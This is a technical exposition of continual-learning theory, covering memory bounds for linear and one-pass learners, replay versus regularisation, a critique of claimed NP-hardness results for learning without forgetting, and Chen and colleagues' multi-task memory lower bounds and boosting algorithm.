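The solution takes d numbers to store, and each free direction takes d more. The first task with a nonzero input uses up at least one direction, so at most d − 1 remain and the total is at most d². A later task lowers the total if any of its inputs has a component along a remaining free direction, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With d = 1,000 weights, the learner stores at most a million numbers, however many tasks arrive. Storing the inputs from 100 tasks of 10,000 examples each would take a billion.

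Replay can use just as little memory here. If a new example's input is a linear combination of stored inputs, the common solution already determines its target, so the learner can discard the example. The learner therefore needs to store at most d examples, which determine the targets of all the others.

Nearly this much storage is also necessary. *Space lower bounds for linear prediction in the streaming model* (Dagan, Kur and Shamir, 2019) proves that one-pass linear regression in d dimensions needs on the order of d² bits of memory, even when some setting of the weights fits every example exactly. The proof constructs a very large collection of subspaces that are all far from one another, and shows that a successful algorithm needs a different memory state for nearly every subspace.

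Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, extend the approach to deep networks one layer at a time. An old example's input to the first layer never changes. If training changes that layer's weights only in directions orthogonal to the old examples' inputs, the layer's outputs on those examples stay the same. These outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same argument applies to each later layer, up to the final output. The learner needs one square matrix per layer and no stored examples.

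The guarantee covers only the examples that went into the matrices, not every possible input from the old tasks. After enough examples, their features often span all of a layer's directions, and the layer's weights can no longer change. Engineers usually avoid this by protecting only an approximation of the old features, which lets the network keep learning but gives up the guarantee.

### Replay and regularisation

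Knoblauch and colleagues use their theorem to explain why replay methods had done better in experiments than regularisation methods, which penalise changes to the weights. Stored examples let a learner reconstruct an approximation of the earlier tasks. They argue that a penalty relies on a strong assumption about where the old and new solution sets overlap, which is usually wrong in practice.

A penalty on changing weights can keep a model from reaching a setting that solves both tasks. Suppose the two-weight model learns B first and ends at (1, 1), then trains on C, which requires w1 = 0. The setting (0, 2) solves both. Elastic weight consolidation stores one importance value per weight, and B's input (1, 1) makes both weights equally important, so the penalty is a strength k times the sum of the squared changes in the two weights. C does not depend on w2, so changing w2 would only increase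 the penalty, and w2 stays at 1 whatever the value of k. The model therefore never reaches (0, 2).

The missing information is that B depends only on the sum of the weights. A penalty of k times (change in w1 + change in w2)² would include it. The model could then lower w1 by 1 and raise w2 by 1 without penalty, and would end at (0, 2). Replaying B's single example also leads to (0, 2).

For linear models with squared error, a penalty can therefore hold everything that replay does. The total loss on all earlier examples is a quadratic function of the weights, and its minimum and a d × d matrix describe it completely, apart from a constant. Recursive least squares, which Nair and colleagues' algorithm matches in this setting, keeps this information in a convenient form. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) gives the update for an example with input x and target y:

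- g = Px / (1 + xᵀPx)
- w ← w + g(y − w·x)
- P ← P − gxᵀP

The matrix P starts as the identity divided by a small constant λ and shrinks along the directions of the inputs seen so far, so later examples move the weights w less in those directions. After every step, w exactly minimises the squared error on all the examples so far plus λ times the squared length of w.

Peng and Vidal classify recursive least squares as a regularisation method. They also compare replaying every stored example with the ideal learner, which stores a projection matrix instead of examples. When a linear model starts from zero weights and sees one example per task, with all examples linearly independent, both methods produce exactly the same weights after every task.

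Peng and colleagues also do not say which of the two families is better. They interpret many methods of both kinds as approximations of the ideal learner, since a constraint that protects old tasks can be turned into a penalty. For replay, they prove a bound on the total expected loss over all tasks. The bound's error term is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of stored examples, so halving it takes about four times as many examples. If the examples in each task are independent draws from one distribution, the bound depends on how many the learner stores but not on which ones.

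The bound is weak for large networks because it is useful only when the number of stored examples per task is well above the number of parameters, so it does not explain why small stores often work. It also limits only the total error across tasks, so a model can have a low average error and still fail one task. Suppose a model outputs the same number for both of its tasks, the correct output is 0 for task 1 and 1 for task 2, and each task allows a squared error of up to 0.3. An output of 0.3 gives errors of 0.09 and 0.49. The average, 0.29, would pass a test on the merged data, but the model fails task 2.

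Results from 2025 and 2026 support only part of the case for replay. Peng and Vidal note that a model trained with replay can still forget when training on a new task begins, an effect known as the stability gap. In Störk's 2026 experiment, preserving 24 stored examples exactly did not prevent clear forgetting on other inputs from the same task. Neither result comes from a direct comparison of replay and regularisation, and the comparisons that Knoblauch and colleagues cite date from 2017 to 2019.

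The linear case suggests why replay might work better than penalty methods in large networks. A full penalty matrix for a network with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods keep only a small part of it, often one number per weight. A stored example takes far less space and still carries information about how the weights act together.

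## Is learning without forgetting computationally intractable?

A learner that has kept all the information it needs about earlier tasks must still find a parameter setting that passes every test, which can be computationally hard. Knoblauch and colleagues claim that this problem is NP-hard in general, even for linear models.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes/no problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, for example, the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "y1 or y2 or not y3". Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but n variables allow 2ⁿ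 assignments. 3-SAT is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP is called NP-complete.

### The claimed theorem

Knoblauch and colleagues reason that finding a parameter setting that solves the new task and all old ones is at least as hard as deciding whether the tasks' solution sets intersect. They conclude in Theorem 1 that optimal continual learning is therefore NP-hard if the possible solution sets include all polytopes or all tropical hypersurfaces, two kinds of geometric shape.

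The theorem depends on the intersection question being NP-complete for these shapes. The paper's appendix cites work by Hans Raj Tiwary for polytopes and by Thorsten Theobald for tropical hypersurfaces, rather than proving this itself.

### Polytopes are easy to intersect

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube. We can describe one by listing the inequalities that define its sides or by listing its corners.

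Knoblauch and colleagues give the example of a linear model that passes a task's test if its error on every data point is at most ε. Each data point, with input x and target y, then gives two inequalities that the model's weights w must satisfy, w·x ≤ y + ε and w·x ≥ y − ε. The model passes several tasks if its weights satisfy all their inequalities. Finding such weights, or showing that none exist, is a linear-programming problem, and Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that linear programming takes polynomial time.

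Suppose an old task for the two-weight model contains the examples of tasks A and E, which are (1, 0) with target 1 and (0, 1) with target 0. With ε = 0.25, its solution set is the square

0.75 ≤ w1 ≤ 1.25 and −0.25 ≤ w2 ≤ 0.25.

The new task is B, with input (1, 1) and target 2, so it requires 1.75 ≤ w1 + w2 ≤ 2.25. Adding the upper limits on w1 and w2 gives w1 + w2 ≤ 1.5, so the tasks have no common solution. If ε is 0.4 instead, the setting (1.3, 0.3) satisfies both tasks. A linear program can also treat ε as an unknown and find the smallest value that allows a common solution, which here is 1/3, at the setting (4/3, 1/3).

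The same method works for any number of weights and tasks. When the inequalities conflict, some weighted sum of them always gives a contradiction, as in the example, and linear programming can find that sum.

The cited hardness results are about a different question. Tiwary (2008), in *On the Hardness of Computing Intersection, Union and Minkowski Sum of Polytopes*, studies the problem of deciding whether the intersection of two polytopes differs from a third. This problem is NP-complete if the first two are both described by their corners, or if one is described by corners and the other by inequalities. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can list all the corners of such an intersection in time polynomial in the combined length of the input and the list.

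A continual learner needs only one point in the intersection. A solution set can have far more corners than inequalities describing it. If 20 weights must each lie between −1 and 1, then 40 inequalities describe the solution set, but it has 1,048,576 corners. Tiwary also notes that linear programming can compute the intersection of two polytopes described by inequalities and remove any redundant inequalities.

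The intersection question can also be solved in polynomial time when the polytopes are described by their corners. A point lies in a polytope exactly when it is a weighted average of the corners, so a linear program can check whether some weighted average of one polytope's corners equals some weighted average of the other's. The polytope half of Theorem 1 is therefore false unless P = NP.

Knoblauch and colleagues also consider a test that limits the average absolute error instead of each error. Written directly in terms of the weights, this test may need up to 2ⁿ inequalities for n examples, one for each pattern of positive and negative errors. But we can add one unknown per example, require it to be at least the size of that example's error, and limit the average of these unknowns. This takes only 2n + 1 inequalities, so the problem is again tractable.

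To use linear programming, the learner has to keep all the inequalities except those that the others imply. In the exact linear case, d² numbers are always enough, but here the number of inequalities to keep can keep growing. Even with two weights, each new example can cut another corner off the common solution set. The linear model with bounded errors may therefore require a lot of memory, but the computation is still tractable.

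### Tropical hypersurfaces can be hard

A tropical polynomial is the minimum of several functions, each a sum of whole-number multiples of the variables plus a constant. Its tropical hypersurface is the set of points where at least two of the functions tie for the minimum. For min(2x, x, 1), the hypersurface consists of the points x = 0, where 2x and x tie at 0, and x = 1, where x and the constant tie at 1.

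Theobald's *On the frontiers of polynomial computations in tropical geometry* translates any 3-SAT formula into tropical hypersurfaces. For each variable, one hypersurface forces its value to be 0 (false) or 1 (true), and further hypersurfaces represent the clauses.

For the shorter clause "y1 or y2", the polynomial is min(x1, 1) + min(x2, 1), which has a tie exactly when x1 = 1 or x2 = 1. For "not y1 or not y2", the polynomial is min(x1, x2, 0). Of the four points with coordinates 0 or 1, only (1, 1) does not produce a tie in this polynomial. The hypersurfaces for the two variables and the two clauses share exactly the points (0, 1) and (1, 0), the assignments that satisfy both clauses. Clauses with three variables work similarly, so the hypersurfaces share a point if and only if the formula has a solution.

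Theobald concludes that deciding whether tropical hypersurfaces share a point is NP-complete, even for polynomials of degree 2, when the number of hypersurfaces and the number of variables are both part of the input. For any fixed number of hypersurfaces, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. The algorithm solves a linear program for each way of choosing which two functions tie in each polynomial. This can still be impractical, since two polynomials with 1,000 functions each could require about 250 billion linear programs.

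Two tropical hypersurfaces are therefore not enough for NP-hardness. Knoblauch and colleagues can still use the result, because a continual learner may have to satisfy any number of earlier tasks, each with its own hypersurface.

Their paper does not name a learning model with such solution sets, but we can construct one. Each input lists the functions in a tropical polynomial, and the model evaluates them at its weights and outputs the gap between the two lowest values. If the target is always 0, each example's solution set is a tropical hypersurface, so the tropical half of the theorem applies to at least one model, though an artificial one.

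### Does it help to know that a solution exists?

Peng and colleagues repeat the claim about polytopes, also citing Tiwary, and reply that the hardness no longer applies once the tasks are assumed to have a common solution, so that efficient continual learning becomes possible.

The assumption does remove the need to decide whether a solution exists, but the learner still has to find one. Suppose some learner always finds a common solution in polynomial time when there is one, with no guarantee about what it does otherwise. We could then solve 3-SAT as follows:

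1. Translate the formula into tasks for the tropical model.
2. Run the learner on these tasks, stopping it if it exceeds its guaranteed time limit.
3. Test its final setting on every task.

If the setting passes, the formula has a solution. If it fails, or the learner runs out of time, there is no common solution, because the learner would have found one. Every step takes polynomial time, so such a learner can exist only if P = NP, even when a common solution is guaranteed to exist.

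The same procedure repairs a gap in Knoblauch and colleagues' argument, which is that the optimal learner never reports that no solution exists. If we require the learner to succeed only when a common solution exists, testing its final setting shows whether there is one, as the proof requires. This does not repair the perfect-memory theorem, because the test uses all the old tasks, which the learner may no longer have.

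Peng and colleagues are right that some problems with a common solution are tractable, but this is usually because the losses are convex. They show that if every task's loss is convex and differentiable, a parameter setting is optimal for the old tasks exactly when the gradient of each old task's loss is zero there. For linear regression, this condition is a system of linear equations. More generally, standard algorithms can efficiently minimise a sum of convex losses whether or not the tasks share a solution. Assuming a common solution only ensures that the result is optimal for every task.

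### Training on all the data is already hard

Knoblauch and colleagues extend their conclusion to neural networks by arguing that the networks' solution sets must be at least as hard to intersect as polytopes. Since polytopes are easy to intersect, this argument does not establish hardness. An older result that does not concern learning tasks in sequence does establish it.

In 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with any number of inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds gives the right output on every training example, even when all the examples are available at once.

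Suppose each example arrives as a separate task. The network can easily fit any one example, but a learner that could always fit all of them together in polynomial time would solve Blum and Rivest's problem. The difficulty comes from fitting many examples with the same small network, regardless of the order in which they arrive.

A learner that stores all its data can retrain from scratch whenever a new task arrives, so a sequence of 100 tasks takes at most 100 rounds of joint training. For such a learner, learning the tasks in sequence cannot turn a tractable joint problem into an NP-hard one. Limited memory may still make the sequence impossible to learn.

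Blum and Rivest's result also depends on the network. They gave an example in which a more powerful representation makes training easier. A network with a separate hidden unit for every training example can memorise the data, as long as no input appears with two different targets. But memorising the examples does not guarantee good performance on other inputs from the same task, and the network needs more hidden units as the data grows.

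### What NP-hardness now implies about running time

NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two usual reasons for believing that they differ: many people have failed to find a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. The question was still open when Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

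Even if P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem need not take exponential time. Researchers who wanted to conclude that a problem does take exponential time usually assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with n variables. Researchers could then extend this lower bound to other problems by translating 3-SAT into them.

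In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an AI-generated algorithm. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time is a polynomial multiplied by

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

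Fortnow also reports a result for NP problems in general. If a standard model of computation can check a proposed solution in T steps, some algorithm can find a solution in time whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than T. This result covers continual learning problems in which a computer can test a proposed setting on all the tasks. Hardness results for continual learning are therefore no longer evidence that the running time must be exponential, though the new algorithms are still far from polynomial.

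They also make no practical difference. For a million variables, the factor log log n / √(log n) is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so even without the hidden constant the exponent would be almost n. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical 3-SAT software.

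### Does hardness explain forgetting in practice?

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so an algorithm that fails on contrived inputs may still work well on the inputs people care about. For example, conflict-driven clause learning can take exponential time on some formulas, but it solves many large ones that arise in hardware design.

Knoblauch and colleagues describe practical continual learning methods as fast heuristics for an NP-hard problem, and argue that this is why reliable methods have been so difficult to design. They also note that many NP-hard problems have approximation algorithms with performance guarantees, and ask whether continual learning might too. Guaranteeing that error on old tasks stays within a wider tolerance could be tractable even where exact success is not.

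However, NP-hardness is a poor explanation for most of the forgetting that researchers observe. In the two-weight model, gradient descent forgets task A even though simple algebra gives a solution to both tasks. Larger networks can often learn both tasks from interleaved examples. In these cases, learning both tasks is tractable, and the network forgets because it trains on the new task without the old data.

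## How fast does the memory requirement grow with the number of tasks?

A linear regression learner with d weights never has to store more than about d² numbers, however many tasks it learns. But Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that for some classes of models, the memory a learner needs grows in proportion to the number of tasks, even with unlimited computing power.

### The model

In this model, each of the k tasks is a distribution over inputs labeled 0 or 1, and each input takes b bits to write down. The learner knows a class of hypotheses, which are functions that label every possible input, and at least one of them labels all the tasks correctly. The VC dimension d measures the richness of the class. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which for linear classifiers is about the number of weights.

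Most of the rules favour the learner. It can draw unlimited examples from the current task, and only the bits it carries from one task to the next count as memory. After the last task, it must use its memory to produce a single function that, with probability at least 99%, has an error of at most ε on every task. The function receives only the input, without a task label. A proper learner must choose this function from the hypothesis class, while an improper learner may output any function. Chen and colleagues regard deep networks as improper learners, so they wanted a bound that covers both kinds.

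Their Theorem 1.1 applies when ε is at most 0.01 and b is at least some constant times log(kd/ε). For any such values there is a class of VC dimension at most 2d on which every one-pass learner, proper or improper, needs on the order of

kdb/ε bits

of memory to learn k + 1 tasks.

The learner needs far more memory than it takes to write down a hypothesis. A class of VC dimension d on b-bit inputs contains at most 2^O(db) hypotheses, so O(db) bits are enough to specify one. For 50 tasks with d = 1,000, b = 100 and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, one hypothesis takes 100,000 bits, but the learner needs 500 million.

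Storing training examples takes about the same amount of memory. A hypothesis that fits about d/ε random examples from a task usually has an error of at most ε on that task. A learner could therefore keep 100,000 examples from each of the 50 tasks and, at the end, look for a hypothesis that fits them all. At 100 bits per example, this also takes 500 million bits. So in the worst case, no one-pass method can reduce memory by more than a constant factor compared with storing a training sample from every task.

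### Alice, Bob and Charlie

A common way to prove memory bounds is to divide the data between two people and count the bits that one must send the other, but this approach fails here. Suppose Alice has the early tasks and Bob has the rest. Alice can send Bob one hypothesis that fits her tasks, which takes about db bits. Bob then outputs a function that correctly labels all the inputs in his own tasks and follows Alice's hypothesis everywhere else. This function makes no errors because the tasks never contradict each other.

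But Bob's function might be extremely long, and a real learner has to fit its final function into its memory. Chen and colleagues therefore add a third person, Charlie, who sees only a message from Bob and has to label one test input.

A simplified version of the proof treats ε as a constant and gives a bound of kd bits. An input consists of a block number from 1 to k, a cell number from 1 to d, and a value from 1 to B, where B = kd. Each hypothesis has one special block. In each cell of that block, it gives the label 1 to a single value and 0 to all the others. It gives the label 1 to every input outside that block.

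- Alice has k tasks, one for each block. Each task contains one random value from every cell of its block, always with the label 1.
- Bob has the last task, which comes from one random block. It contains half of the values in each cell, never including Alice's value, and always with the label 0.
- Charlie gets an input from Bob's block. It is equally likely to come from Alice's task or from Bob's, and Charlie has to say which label it has.

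After Alice's tasks, exactly k hypotheses still fit the data, one for each possible special block. Bob's task shows which one is correct, but by then Alice has sent her message.

In a single cell, if Alice sends nothing about her value, Bob knows only that it is one of the B/2 values missing from his set. Charlie can then distinguish Alice's value from the values in Bob's set only if Bob describes most of that set, which takes on the order of B bits.

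With all kd cells, Alice doesn't know which block Bob has or which cell Charlie will be asked about. If her message is much shorter than kd bits, it contains on average only a small fraction of a bit about each value, and so almost nothing about the one Charlie will need. Bob then has to send on the order of B = kd bits. Alice's message is the learner's memory before the last task and Bob's is its memory afterward, so in either case the learner needs on the order of kd bits.

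### From one bit per cell to b bits

Making B larger does not improve the bound, because Alice can send a short hint. Suppose all three agree in advance on a random division of the values into 100 groups. Alice can send her value's group in seven bits, and Charlie answers 1 if his value is in that group. He mislabels only about 1% of Bob's values, however large B is.

The full proof prevents this by replacing Alice's values with lines. Each cell is now a grid of p × p points, where p is a large prime, and arithmetic is modulo p. There are p² lines with p points each, and any two of them share at most one point. In each cell, Alice has one line and Bob has at least 80% of the points, none of them on Alice's line.

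If Alice's hint leaves p or more lines possible, Charlie must answer 1 on most of the points of each. Because the lines overlap so little, those points cover more than 40% of the grid, so Charlie mislabels many of Bob's points. To leave fewer than p of the p² lines, the hint must be longer than log₂ p bits, a little under b/2. A short message from Bob can't replace a missing hint, because Alice's line could then be any of many lines he has left out.

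The factor 1/ε comes from putting more blocks into each task. With ε = 0.001, each of Alice's tasks covers ten blocks. A function that failed completely on one block would have 10% error on that task, so the learner cannot neglect any block.

The constants make a large difference to the 500 million figure. At ε = 0.01 each task covers only one block, so the factor 1/ε does not yet add anything. A class of VC dimension 1,000 has 500 cells per block, and each line takes about 85 bits. A learner needs only a complete list of Alice's lines for these tasks, which would take about 2 million bits for 50 blocks. That is 50 times the size of one hypothesis in the class, not 5,000 times. The theorem also requires b to exceed an unspecified constant times log(kd/ε), so it describes how memory grows but does not guarantee a particular number of bits at these sizes.

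### How much depends on the choice of tasks

These tasks would be trivial if each input came with a task identifier. All of Alice's examples have the label 1 and all of Bob's have the label 0, so the function would need to store only one bit per task.

The order of the tasks matters just as much. If Bob's task came first, the learner would know the special block from the start and could keep only Alice's lines in that block, which takes about db bits.

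The learner could also save nearly all the memory by failing a single task. Suppose it remembers only the number of Bob's block, which takes six bits for 50 blocks, and outputs 0 on that block and 1 everywhere else. At ε = 0.01, this function is right on Bob's task and on 49 of Alice's 50 tasks, and entirely wrong on the remaining one. The learner therefore needs the 2 million bits only if it must pass every test rather than all but one. Chen and colleagues suggest that replay might achieve a less demanding goal than learning all the tasks, such as passing the test with some high probability.

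The bound still applies to more expressive models. If a large network can represent every hypothesis in the constructed class, a learner that guarantees success on every set of tasks the network can solve must also succeed on Alice's and Bob's tasks. The hope for practical systems is that real tasks are easier. When a new task arrives, the right answer seldom turns out to depend on one arbitrary detail of an old task that nobody could have identified as important. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the argument that worst-case bounds do not always predict practical difficulty, especially in machine learning.

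### Going through the tasks more than once

A learner that sees the same tasks twice avoids this problem. On the first pass, any example with the label 0 shows which block is special. On the second, the learner records only the lines in that block, so about db bits of memory are enough.

Other classes can need more passes, but Chen and colleagues prove that repetition helps for every class. Their Theorem 1.2 gives an improper learner that makes c passes and uses about

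(k/ε)^(2/c) × db bits,

multiplied by a factor that is polynomial in c and log(k/ε). Once c reaches 4 log(k/ε), the first factor is less than 2. In the running example k/ε is 5,000, so this takes 35 passes.

The algorithm is a form of boosting, which combines several moderately accurate hypotheses into one very accurate function. Each pass adds one hypothesis, and the final function is their majority vote. A vote among members of a class need not itself belong to the class, which is why the learner is improper. During each pass, the learner does the following:

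1. It gives every example a weight, which grows by a fixed factor for each earlier hypothesis that got the example wrong. The learner can compute the weight from the stored hypotheses, so it doesn't need to store any weights.
2. On arriving at a task, it estimates the task's total weight from fresh examples. It then draws more examples and keeps each with a probability proportional to its weight.
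3. It replaces some of its stored examples with these new ones, so that each task's share of the store matches its share of the total weight.
4. After the last task, it fits a new hypothesis to the stored examples.

Suppose each hypothesis has a weighted error of at most α, and each mistake multiplies an example's weight by (1 − α)/α. The average weight starts at 1 and grows by a factor of at most 2(1 − α) per pass. If the majority vote gets an example wrong, at least half of the c hypotheses got it wrong, so its weight is at least ((1 − α)/α)^(c/2). The share of such examples in the pooled data can therefore be at most

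(2√(α(1 − α)))^c.

With eight passes, the learner sets α to 0.025. The share of errors is then at most 1 in 10,000. Even if all of these errors fall in one of the 50 tasks, they make up at most 0.5% of that task. The other 0.5% of the allowed error covers a few very heavy examples, which the algorithm discards to avoid drawing too many samples.

The exponent 2/c comes from the choice of α. The learner must store about d/α examples on each pass, and more passes allow a larger α. With eight passes, it stores about 40,000 examples, compared with 5 million for a learner that keeps a full sample from every task. An earlier family of methods weighted whole tasks instead of single examples. As Chen and colleagues note, that approach removes most of the dependence on k, but the memory still grows in proportion to 1/ε.

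The polynomial factor matters at moderate sizes. The proof's full memory bound, with δ = 0.01 for the chance of failure, is on the order of

(k/ε)^(2/c) × db × log(kc/δ) + c⁴ × b × log(kc/δ) + c × db,

plus a negligible term. The table gives values for the running example, again without constants.

| Passes | (k/ε)^(2/c) | First factor times db | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | 500 million bits | 4.6 billion bits |
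| 4 | 71 | 7.1 million | 71 million |
| 8 | 8.4 | 840,000 | 14 million |
| 16 | 2.9 | 290,000 | 79 million |
| 35 | 1.6 | 160,000 | 1.8 billion |

At these sizes, the guarantee is best at around eight passes, and at 35 passes it is worse than storing all the data. The c⁴ term comes from estimating which examples are heaviest. It does not depend on d, so for much richer classes it becomes negligible and the memory approaches the amount needed for a single task.

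These savings require the tasks to repeat. Chen and colleagues mention robots and self-driving cars, which often return to similar environments. A learner that meets each task only once could imitate further passes by replaying stored data, but it would need memory for that data. The guarantee also depends on the algorithm carefully selecting what to keep on each pass, so it does not extend to plain gradient descent on repeated tasks.

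### Proper learners

Repeated passes over the tasks reduce the memory requirement much less for proper learners than for improper ones. By Theorem 1.3, for some classes a proper learner that makes c passes over 2k tasks still needs about kdb/(c³ε) bits, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an improper learner, c appears in the exponent of the memory requirement.

The gap between proper and improper learners appears only when k/ε is large. In the running example, the bound drops below the size of one hypothesis after 17 passes. If k/ε is a billion, an improper learner needs 83 passes to bring its memory close to what one task requires, up to logarithmic factors. After as many passes, a proper learner may still need about 1,700 times db, and the bound allows it to reach db only after about 1,000 passes.

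The proof uses a problem called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each have a table that maps every number from 1 to n to another number. They start at 1, look it up in Alice's table, look up the result in Bob's table, and keep alternating. If they can exchange enough messages to follow the chain step by step, each message needs to contain only the next number, but with fewer messages they need on the order of n/c bits.

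Chen and colleagues construct a class whose hypotheses have several special blocks, each containing the pointer to the next. Half of the tasks contain Alice's table and half contain Bob's, so the learner can follow only a few more pointers in each pass. An error-correcting code ensures that any hypothesis in the class with low error on every task contains the correct pointers. Anyone who reads the learner's final hypothesis can therefore follow the chain to its end.

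Every example in these tasks has the label 1. An improper learner could output a function that always answers 1, which makes no errors and requires no memory of the tasks. A proper learner can't do this, because every hypothesis in the class labels most of its special blocks 0. The memory requirement in Theorem 1.3 therefore comes from having to output a hypothesis in the class, and it puts little restriction on a network that only has to give correct outputs.

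*Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (2024) strengthens the lower bound for pointer chasing and lists continual learning among its applications. Only one of the three factors of c comes from pointer chasing, so a better pointer-chasing bound alone would not remove the other two. One of those comes from dividing the total communication among about 2c messages, and the other comes from the VC dimension of the class, which grows with c.

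### When every example is a new stage

A similar question arises in research on streaming algorithms, with single examples in place of tasks. The learner sees each example once and carries a limited amount of memory from one example to the next.

In this setting, Dagan and colleagues proved that finding a linear separator in d dimensions takes on the order of d² bits, although the separator itself has only d weights. The bound holds even if the learner may misclassify a small constant fraction of the examples and needs to succeed only with probability exponentially small in d. In their proof, one person gets the first half of the data and another gets the second half, so the bound also applies to a continual learner with just two tasks and unlimited working memory during each.

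The perceptron is a classic algorithm that stores only its current weights and changes them after each mistake. It makes few mistakes on examples as they arrive, which gives it low regret. Dagan and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee a low error on the whole data set afterwards, so the perceptron can still forget.

Learners need less memory when the data are easier to separate. If every example has length 1 and some separator leaves them all at least a distance γ from its boundary, a learner can project a random subset of the examples into about 1/γ² dimensions and store only the projections. This takes about 1/γ⁴ bits, ignoring logarithmic factors, whatever the original dimension d. With γ = 0.1, that is about 10,000 bits. For linear regression, several gradient-based methods need to store only about d numbers if they can make multiple passes over the data.

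Finding the best separator can take much more memory than finding a good one. A linear support vector machine finds the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Multipass Linear Sketches for Geometric LP-Type Problems* (2025) proves that a one-pass algorithm needs (1/ε)^Ω(d) words of memory to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum, provided d is less than (1/ε)^0.999. The proof resembles the argument about Alice, in that one person holds a long string of bits and has to send nearly all of it because another person will ask for one of the bits.

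### Trading memory for examples

More data can sometimes replace memory. Brown, Bun and Smith (2022), in *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models*, study one-pass learning from a single distribution. If an input takes b bits, the best classifier takes κ bits and the learner sees N examples, then the learner needs about bκ²/N bits of memory, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds for several natural classes, including sparse linear classifiers, which use only a few of the available features.

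The proof centers on a population with many groups. In each group, one feature may always have the same value, while the others are random. With 50 groups and 1,000 features, a list of the fixed features takes about 500 bits. But if examples are scarce, the learner has to track nearly every feature in every group until it has identified the fixed ones, which takes on the order of 50,000 bits. With ten times as many examples, it could check the features in batches and use about a tenth of the memory.

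Chen and colleagues' learner cannot make this trade. It already has unlimited examples from each task, but it can't return to an earlier task for more after learning from a later one what it should have looked for.

Brown and colleagues also propose an explanation for the common practice in deep learning of training a large network and then compressing it. The larger network has room for information whose relevance becomes clear only later in training. The same would apply to a network that has to learn further tasks, since compressing it after each task may discard information that the next one requires.

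Their bound covers only one pass over the data. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025) extended it to L passes in *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems* and found that the required memory falls by at most a factor of L. Going through N examples L times therefore helps no more than seeing LN new ones.

For some problems, a few extra passes help even less. A parity function indicates whether a chosen subset of an input's bits has an odd sum. Ran Raz proved that a one-pass learner of parities on n bits needs either on the order of n² bits of memory or exponentially many examples. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) extends results of this kind to any constant number of passes. This is consistent with the boosting algorithm because d and b both equal n for parities, so n² equals db. Additional passes can remove the dependence on the number of tasks and on ε, but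 not the remaining db bits.

### Guarantees for less demanding goals

*Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2026) analyses two linear regression tasks learned in sequence. The learner penalises changes along a limited number of directions, chosen by how sharply the first task's loss curves, and stores one vector for each direction. Storing more vectors brings the combined error on both tasks closer to the minimum, and the method can perform about as well as training on both tasks together.

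Nair and colleagues' method keeps the full curvature information. They confirmed in linear regression experiments that it converges to the same solution as joint training.

Replay guarantees for more general models still tend to need stored examples from every task. *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks* (2026) proves an error bound for tasks whose data may depend on one another. The bound is informative only if the memory holds roughly the same number of examples from each task. Random sampling achieves this balance, but a store of 10,000 examples holds 200 per task after 50 tasks and 20 after 500. Keeping the number per task constant therefore requires the store to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

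## How much can a fixed set of weights or synapses hold?

Chen and colleagues let the learner's memory grow with the number of tasks, but most networks have a fixed number of weights, which limits how much they can retain, no matter how they are trained.

Suppose everything a learner carries from one task to the next fits in B bits, so it has at most 2^B possible states. After k unrelated yes/no facts, each equally likely to be true or false, there are 2^k possible histories. A learner that can answer every question about its past must be in a different state after each history, so k can be at most B. If k is larger than B, the chance of answering every question correctly is at most 2^(B−k), which is below one in a thousand when k exceeds B by ten.

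Tolerating some mistakes helps only a little. Getting each answer right 90% of the time still takes about 0.53 bits per fact, so B bits can store at most about 1.9 × B facts. An endless stream of facts eventually exceeds any such limit, so the learner must then overwrite old facts or stop storing new ones.

This argument doesn't depend on the order of the facts, so the same limit applies to a model that trains on all of them at once. But it assumes that the facts are unrelated, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others.

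### The impossibility triangle

Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, turns the counting argument into an "impossibility triangle". According to this theorem, a learner that updates one set of weights task by task cannot combine zero forgetting, online learning and a bounded number of parameters. Online learning here means the new weights depend only on the previous weights and the new task's data. The proof assumes that each of K independent tasks requires at least R bits in the final weights. If the weights hold at most C bits, the learner cannot retain every task once K exceeds C/R.

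The counting argument is sound, but the three properties are not quite enough for the proof. A learner that never changes its weights has all three, because its accuracy on every task never changes. The proof excludes this learner by assuming that R is above zero, so it needs a fourth condition, that the learner learns something from every task. The proof also does not really depend on online learning. A model that trains on all K tasks together has the same C bits and fails at the same point.

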